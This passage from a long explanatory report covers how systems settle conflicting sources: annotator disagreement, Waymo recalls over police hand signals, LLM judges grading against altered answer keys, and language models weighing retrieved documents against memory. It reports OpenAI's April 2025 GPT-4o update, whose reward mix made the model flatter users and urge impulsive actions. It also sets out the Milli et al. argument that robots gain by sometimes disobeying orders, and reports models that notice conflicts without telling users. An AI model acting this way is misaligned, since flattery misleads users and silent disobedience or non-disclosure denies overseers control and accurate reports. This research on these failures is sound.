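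The simulation matched the model's assumptions, since every careful annotator gave their group's label. In practice, someone who sincerely disagrees with their own group would again look careless. The views of small minorities are also hard to detect with so few labels. If a fifth of annotators belong to the minority and five annotators label each item, about a third of items get no minority label and another 41% get only one.

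When nobody has recorded annotators' backgrounds, developers can group people by how often they agree with one another. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) compares this approach with modelling each annotator separately. However, people who misread the instructions in the same way would also form a group, and their shared error would look like a minority view. Many public datasets do not allow this kind of grouping. HelpSteer2, for example, does not identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues had to treat ratings in the same list position as if they came from one person. The original release of the dataset had also removed the pairs on which annotators disagreed most.

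## What happens when sensors, labels and people contradict one another?

So far each conflict has been between sources of the same kind. A lidar and a camera both estimate a distance in metres, and two annotators choose from the same list of labels, so one formula can cover both sources in each pair. Sensors, labels and human feedback have no common unit, because a radar reading measures how far away an object is, a label gives its category, and a thumbs-up records whether a user liked a reply.

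Bayes' rule can sometimes combine contradictory sources because they bear on the same fact, as when a phone's sensors suggest that a student is on a bus and the student reports being at home. A thumbs-up may also carry information about whether a chatbot's answer is true, but possibly very little. If users approve of 80% of the true answers that agree with them and 80% of the false ones, a thumbs-up for such an answer multiplies the odds that it is true by 0.8 ÷ 0.8, or 1, which leaves them unchanged. Developers also want people to like their product, and Bayes' rule can't determine how much accuracy to give up for that.

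A network can learn how much to trust each sensor because human-drawn boxes supply the correct output. When the sources disagree about the correct output, training has no such target. Designers therefore usually decide in advance either to give each source a fixed weight and add up the scores, or to rank the sources so that one overrides another.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model's responses overly agreeable. They flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy.

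OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals affect how the finished model behaves.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This feedback is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it can also favour agreeable answers. Other changes included fresher data and better use of what ChatGPT remembers about a user. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment. Its account doesn't include how the reward signals were weighted or the results of removing one change at a time, so it is unclear how much the feedback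 signal contributed.

### How a new signal can reverse a choice

An invented example shows how adding a reward can weaken another one that nobody has touched. A user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.2 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 1.0. The main reward has a weight of 1 and approval has a weight of *w*, so the totals are

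honest: 1.0 + 0.2*w*

flattering: 0.6 + 1.0*w*.

The totals are equal when 0.8*w* = 0.4, so the preferred answer changes once approval's weight passes 0.5. The last column of the table shows how often the trained chatbot would give the honest answer, using the formula from the previous section with even starting odds and β = 0.1.

| Weight of approval | Honest total | Flattering total | Chatbot gives the honest answer |
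|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 98% |
| 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.85 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 1.15 | 1.35 | 12% |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 2% |

With β at 0.01, raising the weight from 0.45 to 0.55 takes the honest answer from 98% to 2%, so a small adjustment near the crossing point can change the chatbot's behaviour almost completely.

Changes that are harmless separately can also cross that point when combined. Suppose the developer adds two approval signals, thumbs-up and conversation length, each with a weight of 0.3 and the same scores as above. With either signal alone, the honest answer scores higher, 1.06 to 0.90, but with both, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.20 to 1.12. Testing each change separately would not have revealed the problem, which fits OpenAI's description of its own update. The two signals also largely measure the same thing, so adding both nearly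 counts one source twice.

The figure of 0.5 depends on the scales. If an engineer recorded approval from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, the answer would flip at a weight of 0.25. A reward's weight therefore differs from a sensor's weight in inverse-variance weighting, which engineers can derive from measured errors.

Some compromise answers never rank first, whatever the weight. A tactful answer that scores 0.75 on the main reward and 0.55 on approval ranks below the honest answer when *w* is below about 0.71 and below the flattering one when *w* is above about 0.33, so at least one of them always beats it. A developer who wants the tactful answer could instead choose the best-liked answer among those that score at least 0.7 on the main reward. Approval can't make up for a score below that floor, though someone still has to decide where to set it.

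### Why OpenAI released the update

Before the release, OpenAI's own tests gave conflicting results. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. But some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed or dispelled their doubts. It released the model because users had responded well, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

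The A/B test was a poor check for this fault. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same feedback the update had added to training. A model trained to win approval should do well on a test that measures approval, whether users approve because it is useful or because it flatters them. The test and the training signal therefore had correlated errors. The experts' doubts were vague but came from a more independent source.

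As a hypothetical example, suppose one update in ten is seriously sycophantic, and experts have doubts about 60% of the sycophantic updates and 20% of the others. Suppose also that 80% of updates in each group do well in A/B tests. A good A/B result then leaves the chance of sycophancy at 10%, while the experts' doubts raise it to 25%, which could well justify a delay. OpenAI does not report how often its testers had doubts about updates that turned out fine, so the real figure could be much lower or higher.

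OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and by Sunday had realized the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests and to block releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests look good. This is closer to a minimum requirement than to one factor weighed against others, so it should prevent popularity from outweighing a known fault. But a company that blocked every update that made a tester uneasy would also block good ones.

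### When a person directs traffic

Traffic rules rank conflicting signals instead of weighting them. A police officer's raised hand overrides a green light, however clearly the car's cameras detect the light. But the car still has to recognise the officer's instruction and work out how long it applies.

In November 2026, Waymo filed a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, over how its cars behave at intersections where someone directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and the officer was then temporarily obstructed. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the problem as cars failing to stay stopped for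 police hand signals. The recall seems to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, about two weeks before filing the recall. Neither article explains what the software did when the officer was obstructed, so the collision is not evidence that it gave the officer's directions too low a priority.

A ranking of sources does not determine what a system should do when the highest-ranked source disappears from view. Suppose a car has stopped for an officer, and a lorry then blocks its view for five seconds. If officers withdraw a stop signal during 10% of such intervals, there is a 90% chance that the instruction still stands. Not seeing the officer's hand doesn't change that probability, because the lorry would hide the hand whether or not the officer was still signalling. But a program that considered only the signals it could currently see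 would follow the next source in the ranking, perhaps a green light, and drive off. This example illustrates the general problem and does not describe Waymo's software.

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, over closed freeway lanes. Between 1 October and 9 November, its cars were involved in 11 closed-lane incidents, none of which caused a collision or injury, according to Rivers. One car also tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic, and drove briefly onto the shoulder. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, explains that in this manoeuvre, police cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to stop anyone passing. More accurate sensors would not necessarily help, because the road ahead may really be empty, and the conflict is between that fact and what the police want drivers to do.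 Waymo is abstaining by keeping its cars off freeways while it works on a remedy.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted in July for an earlier recall, says the company's cars drove into freeway construction zones because they were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failing to recognise the zone, or both. Better perception would fix only the failure to recognise the zone. A car that correctly identified both the construction zone and the other hazard would still need a better rule for choosing between them.

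### Asking the person again

Sensors and people are easier to reconcile when both report on the same fact and the system can ask the person again. Zhang, Zeni and colleagues used this approach in a phone app that asks students where they are (*Skeptical Learning*, 2022). *Dealing with Mislabeling via Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhang, Passerini and Giunchiglia, 2020) describes an earlier version.

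The app records data from the phone's sensors, such as its movement and the wifi networks nearby, and a predictor learns to infer the student's location from that data. At first the system treats every answer from the student as correct. Once the predictor has a good enough record, the system compares its prediction with each new answer:

1. If the two are compatible, such as "bus" and "vehicle", the system accepts the more general one.
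2. If they conflict, it multiplies the predictor's past accuracy on its label by the score the predictor gives that label now. This is the predictor's confidence.
3. It multiplies the student's past accuracy on the label they gave by a constant, θ. If the predictor's confidence is no higher than the result, the system accepts the student's answer and retrains the predictor on it.
4. If the predictor's confidence is higher, the system shows the student its prediction and asks again. It then accepts whatever the student answers.

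The researchers set θ to 0.2. If a student has been right about "home" 80% of the time, the predictor's confidence must exceed 0.16 for the system to question that label. If the predictor has been right about "on the move" half the time and now gives it a score of 0.6, its confidence is 0.3, so the system asks the student again. The predictor can therefore trigger a question even when it is much less reliable than the student. This is reasonable because a question takes little effort to answer and the student's answer is final. Unlike a fixed weight, the method also adjusts to reliability on each label.

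The researchers tested it on data from 72 students at the University of Trento, who received questions every half hour for a week. They checked the answers about location and travel against maps of university buildings, the place where each student spent most nights, and Google's movement data for the 32 students who shared it. Only 21.6% of students got 10% or less of their answers wrong, while 27.0% got more than 25% wrong. These percentages match a group of 37 students, so the researchers could probably check only about half of the participants.

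The researchers compared the method with three alternatives. One always accepted the student's answer, another discarded every conflicting example, and the third asked again every time. The table shows how often each predictor correctly chose between home, university, on the move and elsewhere at the end of the test. Its figures are sums of the correct predictions that the researchers report.

| Students' error rate | Always accepts | Discards conflicts | Skeptical Learning | Always asks again |
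|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 63% | 36% | 65% | 82% |
| 10–25% | 56% | 27% | 63% | 83% |
| Over 25% | 34% | 19% | 45% | 86% |

Skeptical Learning helped most with the least reliable students. It asked them again 23% as often as the version that always asked again, compared with 13% for the most reliable group. The researchers conclude that its results come reasonably close to those of always asking. But on the measure in the table, it closed only about a fifth of the gap to always asking for the least reliable students, with about a fifth as many questions. The researchers did not test a version that asked at random moments, so it is unclear how much the method gains from choosing when to ask.

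Discarding conflicts gave the worst results in every group, but this may be weak evidence about discarding disputed data in general. After the initial phase, the published algorithm retrains its predictor only when there is a conflict, so a version that ignores conflicts stops learning.

The main limitation is that no student responded to a challenge. The researchers ran the comparison on stored data and assumed that students would give the true answer when asked again. A student who had misunderstood the question might give the same wrong answer, and the system would then accept it.

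### When a judge disagrees with the answer key

Developers often use a language model as a judge to grade other models' answers against a reference answer. The reference may contradict what the judge learned in training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested 13 judges by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones. Each judge then graded one answer that matched the wrong reference and one that matched the correct one. The judges were told to grade by the reference provided, so they should have accepted the first answer and rejected the second.

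The wrong reference was either a plausible mistake or a random name or term of the same type. The table gives the judges' accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, before and after the replacement.

| Judge | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
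| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

A judge that rejected every answer would score 50%. Since Llama scored 36.2%, it must have accepted more than a quarter of the answers that contradicted the new reference. But the most common error across the judges was rejecting an answer that matched the new reference.

The judges could follow the procedure when it did not conflict with what they had learned. When the researchers replaced the reference with the judge's own wrong answer, accuracy was almost the same as with the original reference. Accuracy fell further when the replacement was a famous person than when it was an obscure one. It fell less on questions about facts that change quickly, probably because the judges had weaker memories of those facts.

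Changing the prompt helped only partly. On the science questions with random replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 48.7 percentage points with the standard prompt and by 34.1 with a firmer instruction. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points. With plausible replacements, however, step-by-step reasoning reduced the drop from 22.0 to 17.8 points.

The weakness may be much smaller in current judges than in GPT-4o, although Lee and colleagues conclude that it persists as models become more capable. Larger Llama and Qwen models were not consistently better than smaller ones, but GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets. On the random science replacements, the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost 13.8 points, while the ordinary version lost 49.3. These results suggest that the type of training matters more than size.

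A judge with these instructions should follow the reference, but doing so isn't always the best way to find the truth. Suppose a reference answer has a 3.3% chance of being wrong, in line with the audit of test sets by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, and a judge that is right 80% of the time disagrees with it. If the judge would disagree with any wrong reference, the odds that the reference is right are (0.967 ÷ 0.033) × 0.2, or about 5.9 to 1. If the judge is right 99% of the time on such questions, the odds are about 0.29 to 1, so the reference is probably wrong.

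When a judge silently overrides the reference, its grades are hard to interpret because nobody knows which standard it applied. It is better for the judge to grade by the reference and separately flag any references that appear wrong, so that a person can check them.

### When should a machine disobey?

When a machine has to act at once, it cannot just flag an instruction that conflicts with its own evidence; it must decide whether to obey. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyses this choice mathematically. It considers a person who knows what they want but sometimes gives an order that does not serve it. The robot infers the person's preferences from their orders over time.

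A robot can't do better than obey a person who never gives a mistaken order. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, a robot that acts on the person's inferred preferences can do better than one that follows every order literally. But it does better only when it disobeys, so designers can't get the full benefit from a robot that always obeys.

For example, suppose a household robot has made its owner decaffeinated coffee on each of the last nine evenings, as ordered, and tonight the owner orders regular. A simple model might assume that the owner's preference never changes and that each order has an independent 20% chance of being a slip. Each order then shifts the odds by a factor of 4, so nine orders against one give odds of 4⁸, or about 65,000 to 1, in favour of decaffeinated. A robot that relied on this model would ignore tonight's order.

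The robot's model may be wrong. For example, it leaves out the possibility that the owner has to drive home late tonight. If there is a 5% chance that something like this has changed what the owner wants, the odds in favour of decaffeinated fall to (0.95 × 0.2) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8), or 4.75 to 1. At a 20% chance, the odds are even. When both mistakes are equally bad, the robot should obey if the chance that the owner has a reason it doesn't know about is higher than the chance of a slip.

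Milli and colleagues also simulated this problem and found that a robot whose model left out things the person cared about could do worse than one that simply obeyed. They conclude that robots should sometimes depart from orders but err on the side of obedience. More data from the same person does not necessarily fix a wrong model. Another hundred evenings of decaffeinated coffee would make the robot more certain of the usual preference but give it no information about tonight's drive.

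The same reasoning gives different results for the police officer and the student. An officer who stops a car on a road that looks clear may well know about an ambulance or an accident that the car's sensors can't detect, so the car has good reason to obey. A student who reports being at home while their phone is moving at the speed of a bus is less likely to have an explanation like that, so the system has more reason to doubt the answer. Even then, it can ask the student, which takes a few seconds and doesn't require it to decide who is right. The household robot could also ask before making the coffee.

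A machine that infers what people want can also fail by giving them what they seem to ask for. A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer at the time. Treating it as evidence that the answer was good for the user assumes that people rarely approve of advice that is bad for them, and the GPT-4o update gives reason to doubt that.

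## How do language models settle contradictions between documents and memory?

Like the judges that graded against an altered answer key, any language model that reads retrieved documents has two sources, the text it is given and what it learned in training. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of Argentina, football's world champions until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before the final should prefer a news report of the result to its memory, but it should prefer its memory to a web page that gives London as the capital of Poland.

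Documents can also contradict one another. Instructing a model to trust documents over its memory settles conflicts between the two, even if the documents are wrong, but it doesn't help the model choose between two documents that disagree.

### A contest between two sets of scores

A language model gives each possible answer a score, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. To see what the documents contribute, researchers run the same question with and without them. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, describe the contest as a weighted sum:

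total = λ × (score without documents) + (1 − λ) × (score with documents).

The model chooses the answer with the highest total, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, represents how much it relies on memory. Suppose a page wrongly states that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

| | Canberra | Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| Score without the page | 6 | 2 |
| Score with the page | 3 | 6 |
| Total if λ = 0.40 | 4.20 | 4.40 |
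| Total if λ = 0.45 | 4.35 | 4.20 |

The answer changes from Sydney to Canberra when λ reaches about 0.43. With λ at 0.40, it would also change to Canberra if the page were slightly less convincing and gave Sydney a lead of 2.6 points instead of 3.

The formula is a simplification, because a model that has read the page produces only the second set of scores. But it shows why the outcome is unstable when the page and the model's memory are closely matched. Under Bayes' rule, the balance between them would depend on how often each is right about such questions. Mohsin and colleagues argue that training instead sets the balance by what best predicts text, so it can shift with the wording or layout of the input.

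The wording and structure of a prompt can strongly affect whether a model repeats a false statement or gives the answer it memorised. Fouilhé and colleagues put a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", before a question and tested 31 models from four families. Rewording the question alone changed how often a model gave the memorised answer by up to 95 percentage points. Adding a paragraph about plant cells between the statement and the question raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B, an older model, but lowered it by up to 39 points in the newer Ministral family. Replacing the one-line false statement with a fluent passage that elaborated on it made the false answer more likely in all 31 models.

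### What makes a model keep its memory

When a document contradicts what they memorised, models tend to keep their memory of well-known subjects. In 17 of the 31 models, the memorised capital was given clearly more often for countries that people write about a lot. This pattern disappeared in Qwen3-14B and in Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that these two models trained on so much text that they store even obscure capitals firmly, or that the study's measure of how often people mention a country doesn't match the training data. Larger models also kept their memory more often, partly because small ones sometimes hadn't memorised the answer. For example, the GPT-2 models could not name the author of any book in the test, even when they were given no false statement.

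A model's confidence in its memory also affects which source it follows. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B passages that contradicted what it had learned. It kept its memorised answer on 42.6% of easy questions but only 12.4% of hard ones. This is roughly consistent with Bayes' rule if the model's memory is more reliable on easy questions.

Augenstein (2025) reports in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that documents influenced models least on facts that change regularly and most on facts that never change. How often a fact changes predicted a document's influence better than the fact's popularity did. Users need models to rely more on documents for changeable facts, since documents are most useful when a fact has changed. Part of the result may come from the measure, which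 records how far a document shifts the model's distribution of answers. A model that learned several answers to a question may shift less. Lee and colleagues' judges showed the opposite pattern, following altered references more readily on fast-changing facts, so the finding may not apply to every task or to newer models.

Augenstein also found that documents from real searches rarely contradict a model's memory, and that artificial test sets exaggerate the effect of such contradictions. Search results do often conflict with each other.

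### When documents contradict each other

*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ContextConflict, a test of such conflicts with 5,781 cases. About 70% of the cases come unaltered from existing datasets. For the rest, GPT-5 wrote conflicting evidence or added dates, but the correct answers came from the original datasets or human annotators.

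| Conflict | Cases | Example | Desired response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 960 | A man was at one university in the early 2000s and, by 2038, had spent 14 years at another. Where was he in 2030? | The second university |
| Misinformation | 1,004 | One text reports that a drug helps clear lung scarring in mice, and two false ones deny it | It helps |
| Inferential | 787 | Some premises suggest that a choral conductor loved music, and others that his interest was historical | Uncertain |
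| Ambiguity | 1,000 | Peter Cusack is a musician in one text and a rugby league player in another | Cover both people |
| Granularity | 1,020 | One diagnosis names a broad syndrome and another a specific infection within it | Explain that they are compatible |
| Perspective | 1,010 | Should the school day be longer? | Present every side |

The first three types have a correct answer, so the researchers could measure accuracy.

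| Model | Temporal | Misinformation | Inferential |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 61.5% | 43.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 61.9% | 54.6% | 44.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.7% | 38.6% | 42.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64.5% | 51.4% | 44.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 63.2% | 51.8% | 35.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 49.7% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5% | 27.5% | 24.8% |

The misinformation scores partly measure memory, because GPT-5 wrote many of the false texts in the same scientific style as the true ones, and a model often needs outside knowledge to tell them apart. In the drug example, a majority vote among the texts gives the wrong answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest misinformation score of the larger models, and the supplied texts supported 89.9% of the statements in its responses, the highest share of any model. It may have followed the documents where relying on its memory would have given better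 answers.

The low inferential scores are harder to excuse, because the texts in the logic problems contain everything the model needs. The choral conductor question offers three answers, so a model guessing at random would get a third of such questions right.

All seven models now have successors, so the exact scores are out of date. But the problem probably persists, since the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash missed nearly half of the planted misinformation in Khatri and colleagues' experiment.

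### The pull of the first document

For the three types without a single correct answer, Yang and colleagues measured how evenly each response drew on the documents. They gave a separate small model every possible combination of the documents, measured the probability it assigned to the response each time, and calculated each document's average contribution. In Llama-3.1-8B's responses, the first document contributed 69.0% in ambiguity cases (an equal share would have been about 34%), 38.4% in granularity cases (about 19%) and 35.0% in perspective cases (about 22%). The first document also dominated in the other six models.

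The small scoring model could itself be biased towards earlier text. But its ratings agreed with those of two human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, so such a bias probably doesn't fully explain the result.

Shuffling the documents didn't solve the problem. The first document still contributed 59.0% in ambiguity cases, so a single shuffle mainly changes which document has the advantage. A system could instead answer with the documents in several orders and check whether the answers agree, though each extra order requires another run.

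Order also matters in other experiments, but coming first is not always an advantage. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) tested biomedical questions by adding an incorrect document to a prompt that contained a correct one. The correct answer's lead in the models' scores shrank by an average of 2.40 points when the correct document came first and 3.79 when the incorrect one did. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that models were less likely to abandon an answer when the evidence confirming it came first.

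*Wait, Which Look Should Multimodal Reasoning Models Believe?* (2026) studied models that sometimes write down two conflicting clues while reasoning about an image, and found that the later clue had more influence. Even with a hint that the clues conflicted, accuracy was 81.8% when the correct clue came last and 66.6% when the incorrect clue came last. A designer who wants to put the most reliable document in the most influential position therefore has to find out which position that is for the specific model and task.

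### Models often detect a conflict without reporting it

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a model's internal activity differs when its documents conflict. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on Llama-3.1-8B's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. In the model's middle and later layers, the probe scored a conflicting case higher than a consistent one more than 85% of the time for most conflict types. The main exceptions were conflicts that required several steps of reasoning. For news articles that slanted the same event differently, the probe did little better than chance.

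The consistent cases were mostly copies of the conflicting ones with some documents removed, so the probe may partly have detected shorter prompts. Prompt length can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers made the consistent versions of the news cases in the same way. Still, a successful probe shows that the information is present but doesn't show that the model uses it.

Models often fail to mention conflicts that they can recognize. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) instructed models to adopt two incompatible personas. When asked directly whether the personas were compatible, the models raised the conflict in some form in 96% of responses. When they carried out a task under the same instructions, they raised it in only 50% of responses and stated that the personas were incompatible in just 7%. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), every prompt contained a conflict between the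 supplied text and what the models had learned, but only about a third of responses mentioned it. Gemini and two open-weight models noted the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user.

Noticing a conflict does not guarantee a correct answer either. The image reasoning study examined 200 cases in which a model had received a hint about the conflict and still answered wrongly. In 89 of them, the model kept the wrong clue.

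### Measuring hidden disagreement

An answer can be misleading even if a document supports every sentence. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that recommended vaccination for everyone without mentioning exceptions such as severe allergies, although some of the pages it had retrieved discussed them. This answer would pass many existing measures because they require only one supporting document.

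ConflictScore splits a response into separate claims and uses a language model to judge whether each document supports each claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant. It then calculates two scores, and lower is better for both. The first is the share of claims that have both supporting and contradicting documents. In one example, four of six claims had both, for a score of 0.67, while an older measure gave the response a perfect score. The second score averages the share of contradicting documents over all claims, leaving out irrelevant documents. A claim that mentions the exceptions does well because a document counts as support even if it backs only part of the claim.

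The comparison step works well. On 2,293 test cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash found 90% of the conflicts, and 98% of the conflicts it flagged were real. Liu and colleagues examined 50 of the errors and found that 28 came from mistakes in the test's labels.

They then had three models write reports on 100 disputed topics from conflicting documents. The table shows the share of claims that at least one document supported and another contradicted.

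| Model | No mention of conflict | Told to be cautious | Detailed rules on conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 51.3% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 52.7% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.9% | 52.0% | 55.8% |

Newer models therefore still make many claims that some of their documents contradict, and instructions help little. But the second score was only about 0.15 for GPT-5.4 Mini, so the average disputed claim was supported by more than two thirds of the relevant documents. A balanced report can also get a worse first score. If a model writes "A reports a benefit; B reports none", the method may count two claims, each contradicted by the other document. This may be why Qwen3's score got worse under detailed rules, which required models to attribute their information.

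### Finding the conflict before answering

One remedy is to detect conflicts in a separate step and pass the result to the model. Liu and colleagues tried this with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A model answered from ten web pages, used ConflictScore to check its answer for conflicts, and then answered again with those conflicts included in its input. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and by 1.0 to 2.4 percentage points for three other models. Part of the improvement came from asking the models to use evidence more carefully. Compared with a prompt that asked for this without ConflictScore, the method raised accuracy by 0.8 to 2.2 points.

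Where ConflictScore found conflicts, Gemini corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. The method's main weakness is that it detects disagreement between documents but does not estimate which are reliable. In one case, a model first answered correctly that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer because several pages claimed that chewing was illegal. The method is also slow, since checking a response with 20 claims against 10 documents requires 200 comparisons.

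Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, use a detector that needs less computation. Two small networks compare the question with the document, one for topic and one for factual consistency, and a third signal estimates whether the model can answer from memory. The system converts the three results into a short series of numbers and places it before the prompt. Misleading documents displaced the model's own knowledge 29.3 percentage points less often than with prompting alone, and the model recovered missing knowledge from documents 21.4 points more often, so the method doesn't simply favour one source.

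A conflict detector's success depends mainly on not missing conflicts. Suppose 30% of retrieved documents are misleading, and the model errs 10% of the time on good documents that raise no alarm, 12% when the detector raises an alarm, and 80% when it misses a misleading document. If the detector misses 20% of misleading documents and raises a false alarm on 5% of good ones, the overall error rate is 14.8%. Halving the misses lowers it to 12.7%, while removing every false alarm lowers it only to 14.7%. In a test on artificial conflicts, Ye and colleagues' detector scored 84.3 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, compared with 71.2 for prompting. They tested only small models, with up to 13 billion parameters.

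### Contrasting the answers with and without documents

A second remedy changes how the model chooses its words. Contrastive decoding runs the model with and without the documents and amplifies the difference:

new score = (1 + *a*) × ln(probability with documents) − *a* × ln(probability without documents).

Suppose a newly published page raises the probability of an updated answer from 5% to 45%, leaving the old answer ahead at 55%. With *a* = 1, the method raises the updated answer to 93%. But it also amplifies accidental shifts. If an irrelevant page raises the probability of a wrong answer from 5% to 10%, the method raises it to 19%.

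*Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) describes a method that first predicts whether there is a conflict. If there is none, it uses ordinary decoding; if there is one, it adjusts the strength of the preference for documents word by word. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) also replaces the uniform preference for documents with a rule that depends on the conflict. However, as Yang and colleagues point out, the basic method treats all the documents as one block, so it cannot correct the model's bias toward the first document.

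### Steering the model's activations

A third remedy changes the model's activations directly. Lou and colleagues calculated the difference between a model's average activations on questions alone and on the same questions with a contradictory passage. Adding a multiple of this difference at one layer shifts the model towards memory, and subtracting it shifts the model towards the document. On a standard set of altered passages, steering towards memory raised the share of memorised answers by 8 to 48 percentage points in four models, and steering towards documents raised the share of document answers by 6 to 19 points.

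They also compared steering with CK-PLUG, a decoding method, on two retrieval tests. The table shows the scores in percent.

| Model | RGB: unchanged | CK-PLUG | Steering | CRAG: unchanged | CK-PLUG | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0 | 71.0 | 82.0 | 23.7 | 25.1 | 25.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.0 | 74.3 | 79.0 | 27.5 | 28.3 | 30.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71.0 | 81.0 | 88.0 | 26.6 | 27.0 | 27.7 |
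| Mistral-7B | 81.0 | 82.0 | 86.0 | 27.3 | 28.2 | 28.5 |

RGB supplies deliberately false documents and gives the model credit for following them, so the large gains there show that the steered model follows documents more often, not that it is more accurate. Steering gained at most 2.5 points on CRAG, which is closer to ordinary use because its retrieved passages may be long, outdated or only partly relevant. Even when there was no conflict, steering towards documents made 8% to 15% of previously correct answers wrong, depending on the dataset. Someone also has to choose whether to steer the model towards the documents or towards its memory.

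Yang and colleagues used steering to reduce the influence of the first document. They processed each document separately, averaged the activations, and shifted the model's activations towards that average when it read the documents together. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 19.5% to 38.7% on temporal conflicts and from 24.8% to 37.0% on inferential ones. GPT-OSS-20B gained only 0.9 points on temporal conflicts but 10 on inferential ones, where its 45.7% accuracy was slightly above that of the best unsteered model. Both kinds of steering require access to a model's internals, so users of closed models cannot apply them.

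Augenstein reports that in a comparison of many techniques, from prompting to changes inside the model, none was clearly best. Giving documents more equal influence suits a summary of opinions. But on a factual question, one reliable document should outweigh several unreliable ones, and Yang and colleagues' method does not estimate which documents are reliable.

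## Do language models give reliable sources more weight?

Some language models give reliable sources more weight, but many can identify the more reliable of two sources and still barely use that knowledge when they choose an answer. Under Bayes' rule, a source's reliability determines how far its report should shift the odds. Three studies from 2026 tested whether models follow this rule by keeping the conflicting claims fixed and changing only what the model read about the sources or their evidence.

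### Which kinds of source models follow

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open-weight models. They invented the facts and the sources so the models could not answer from memory. In each of the 7,440 conflicts, two tables about the same fictional person, building or product differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The researchers attributed each table to a government agency, a newspaper, a named person or a social media account such as @GrantedMortal7505.

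The researchers measured how much the model's probability for an answer changed when they named the sources. If a model gives an answer a probability of 50% with no sources named, and 65% when a government agency supports it and a social media account supports the other answer, its preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. The researchers showed the model every pair of tables in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first table.

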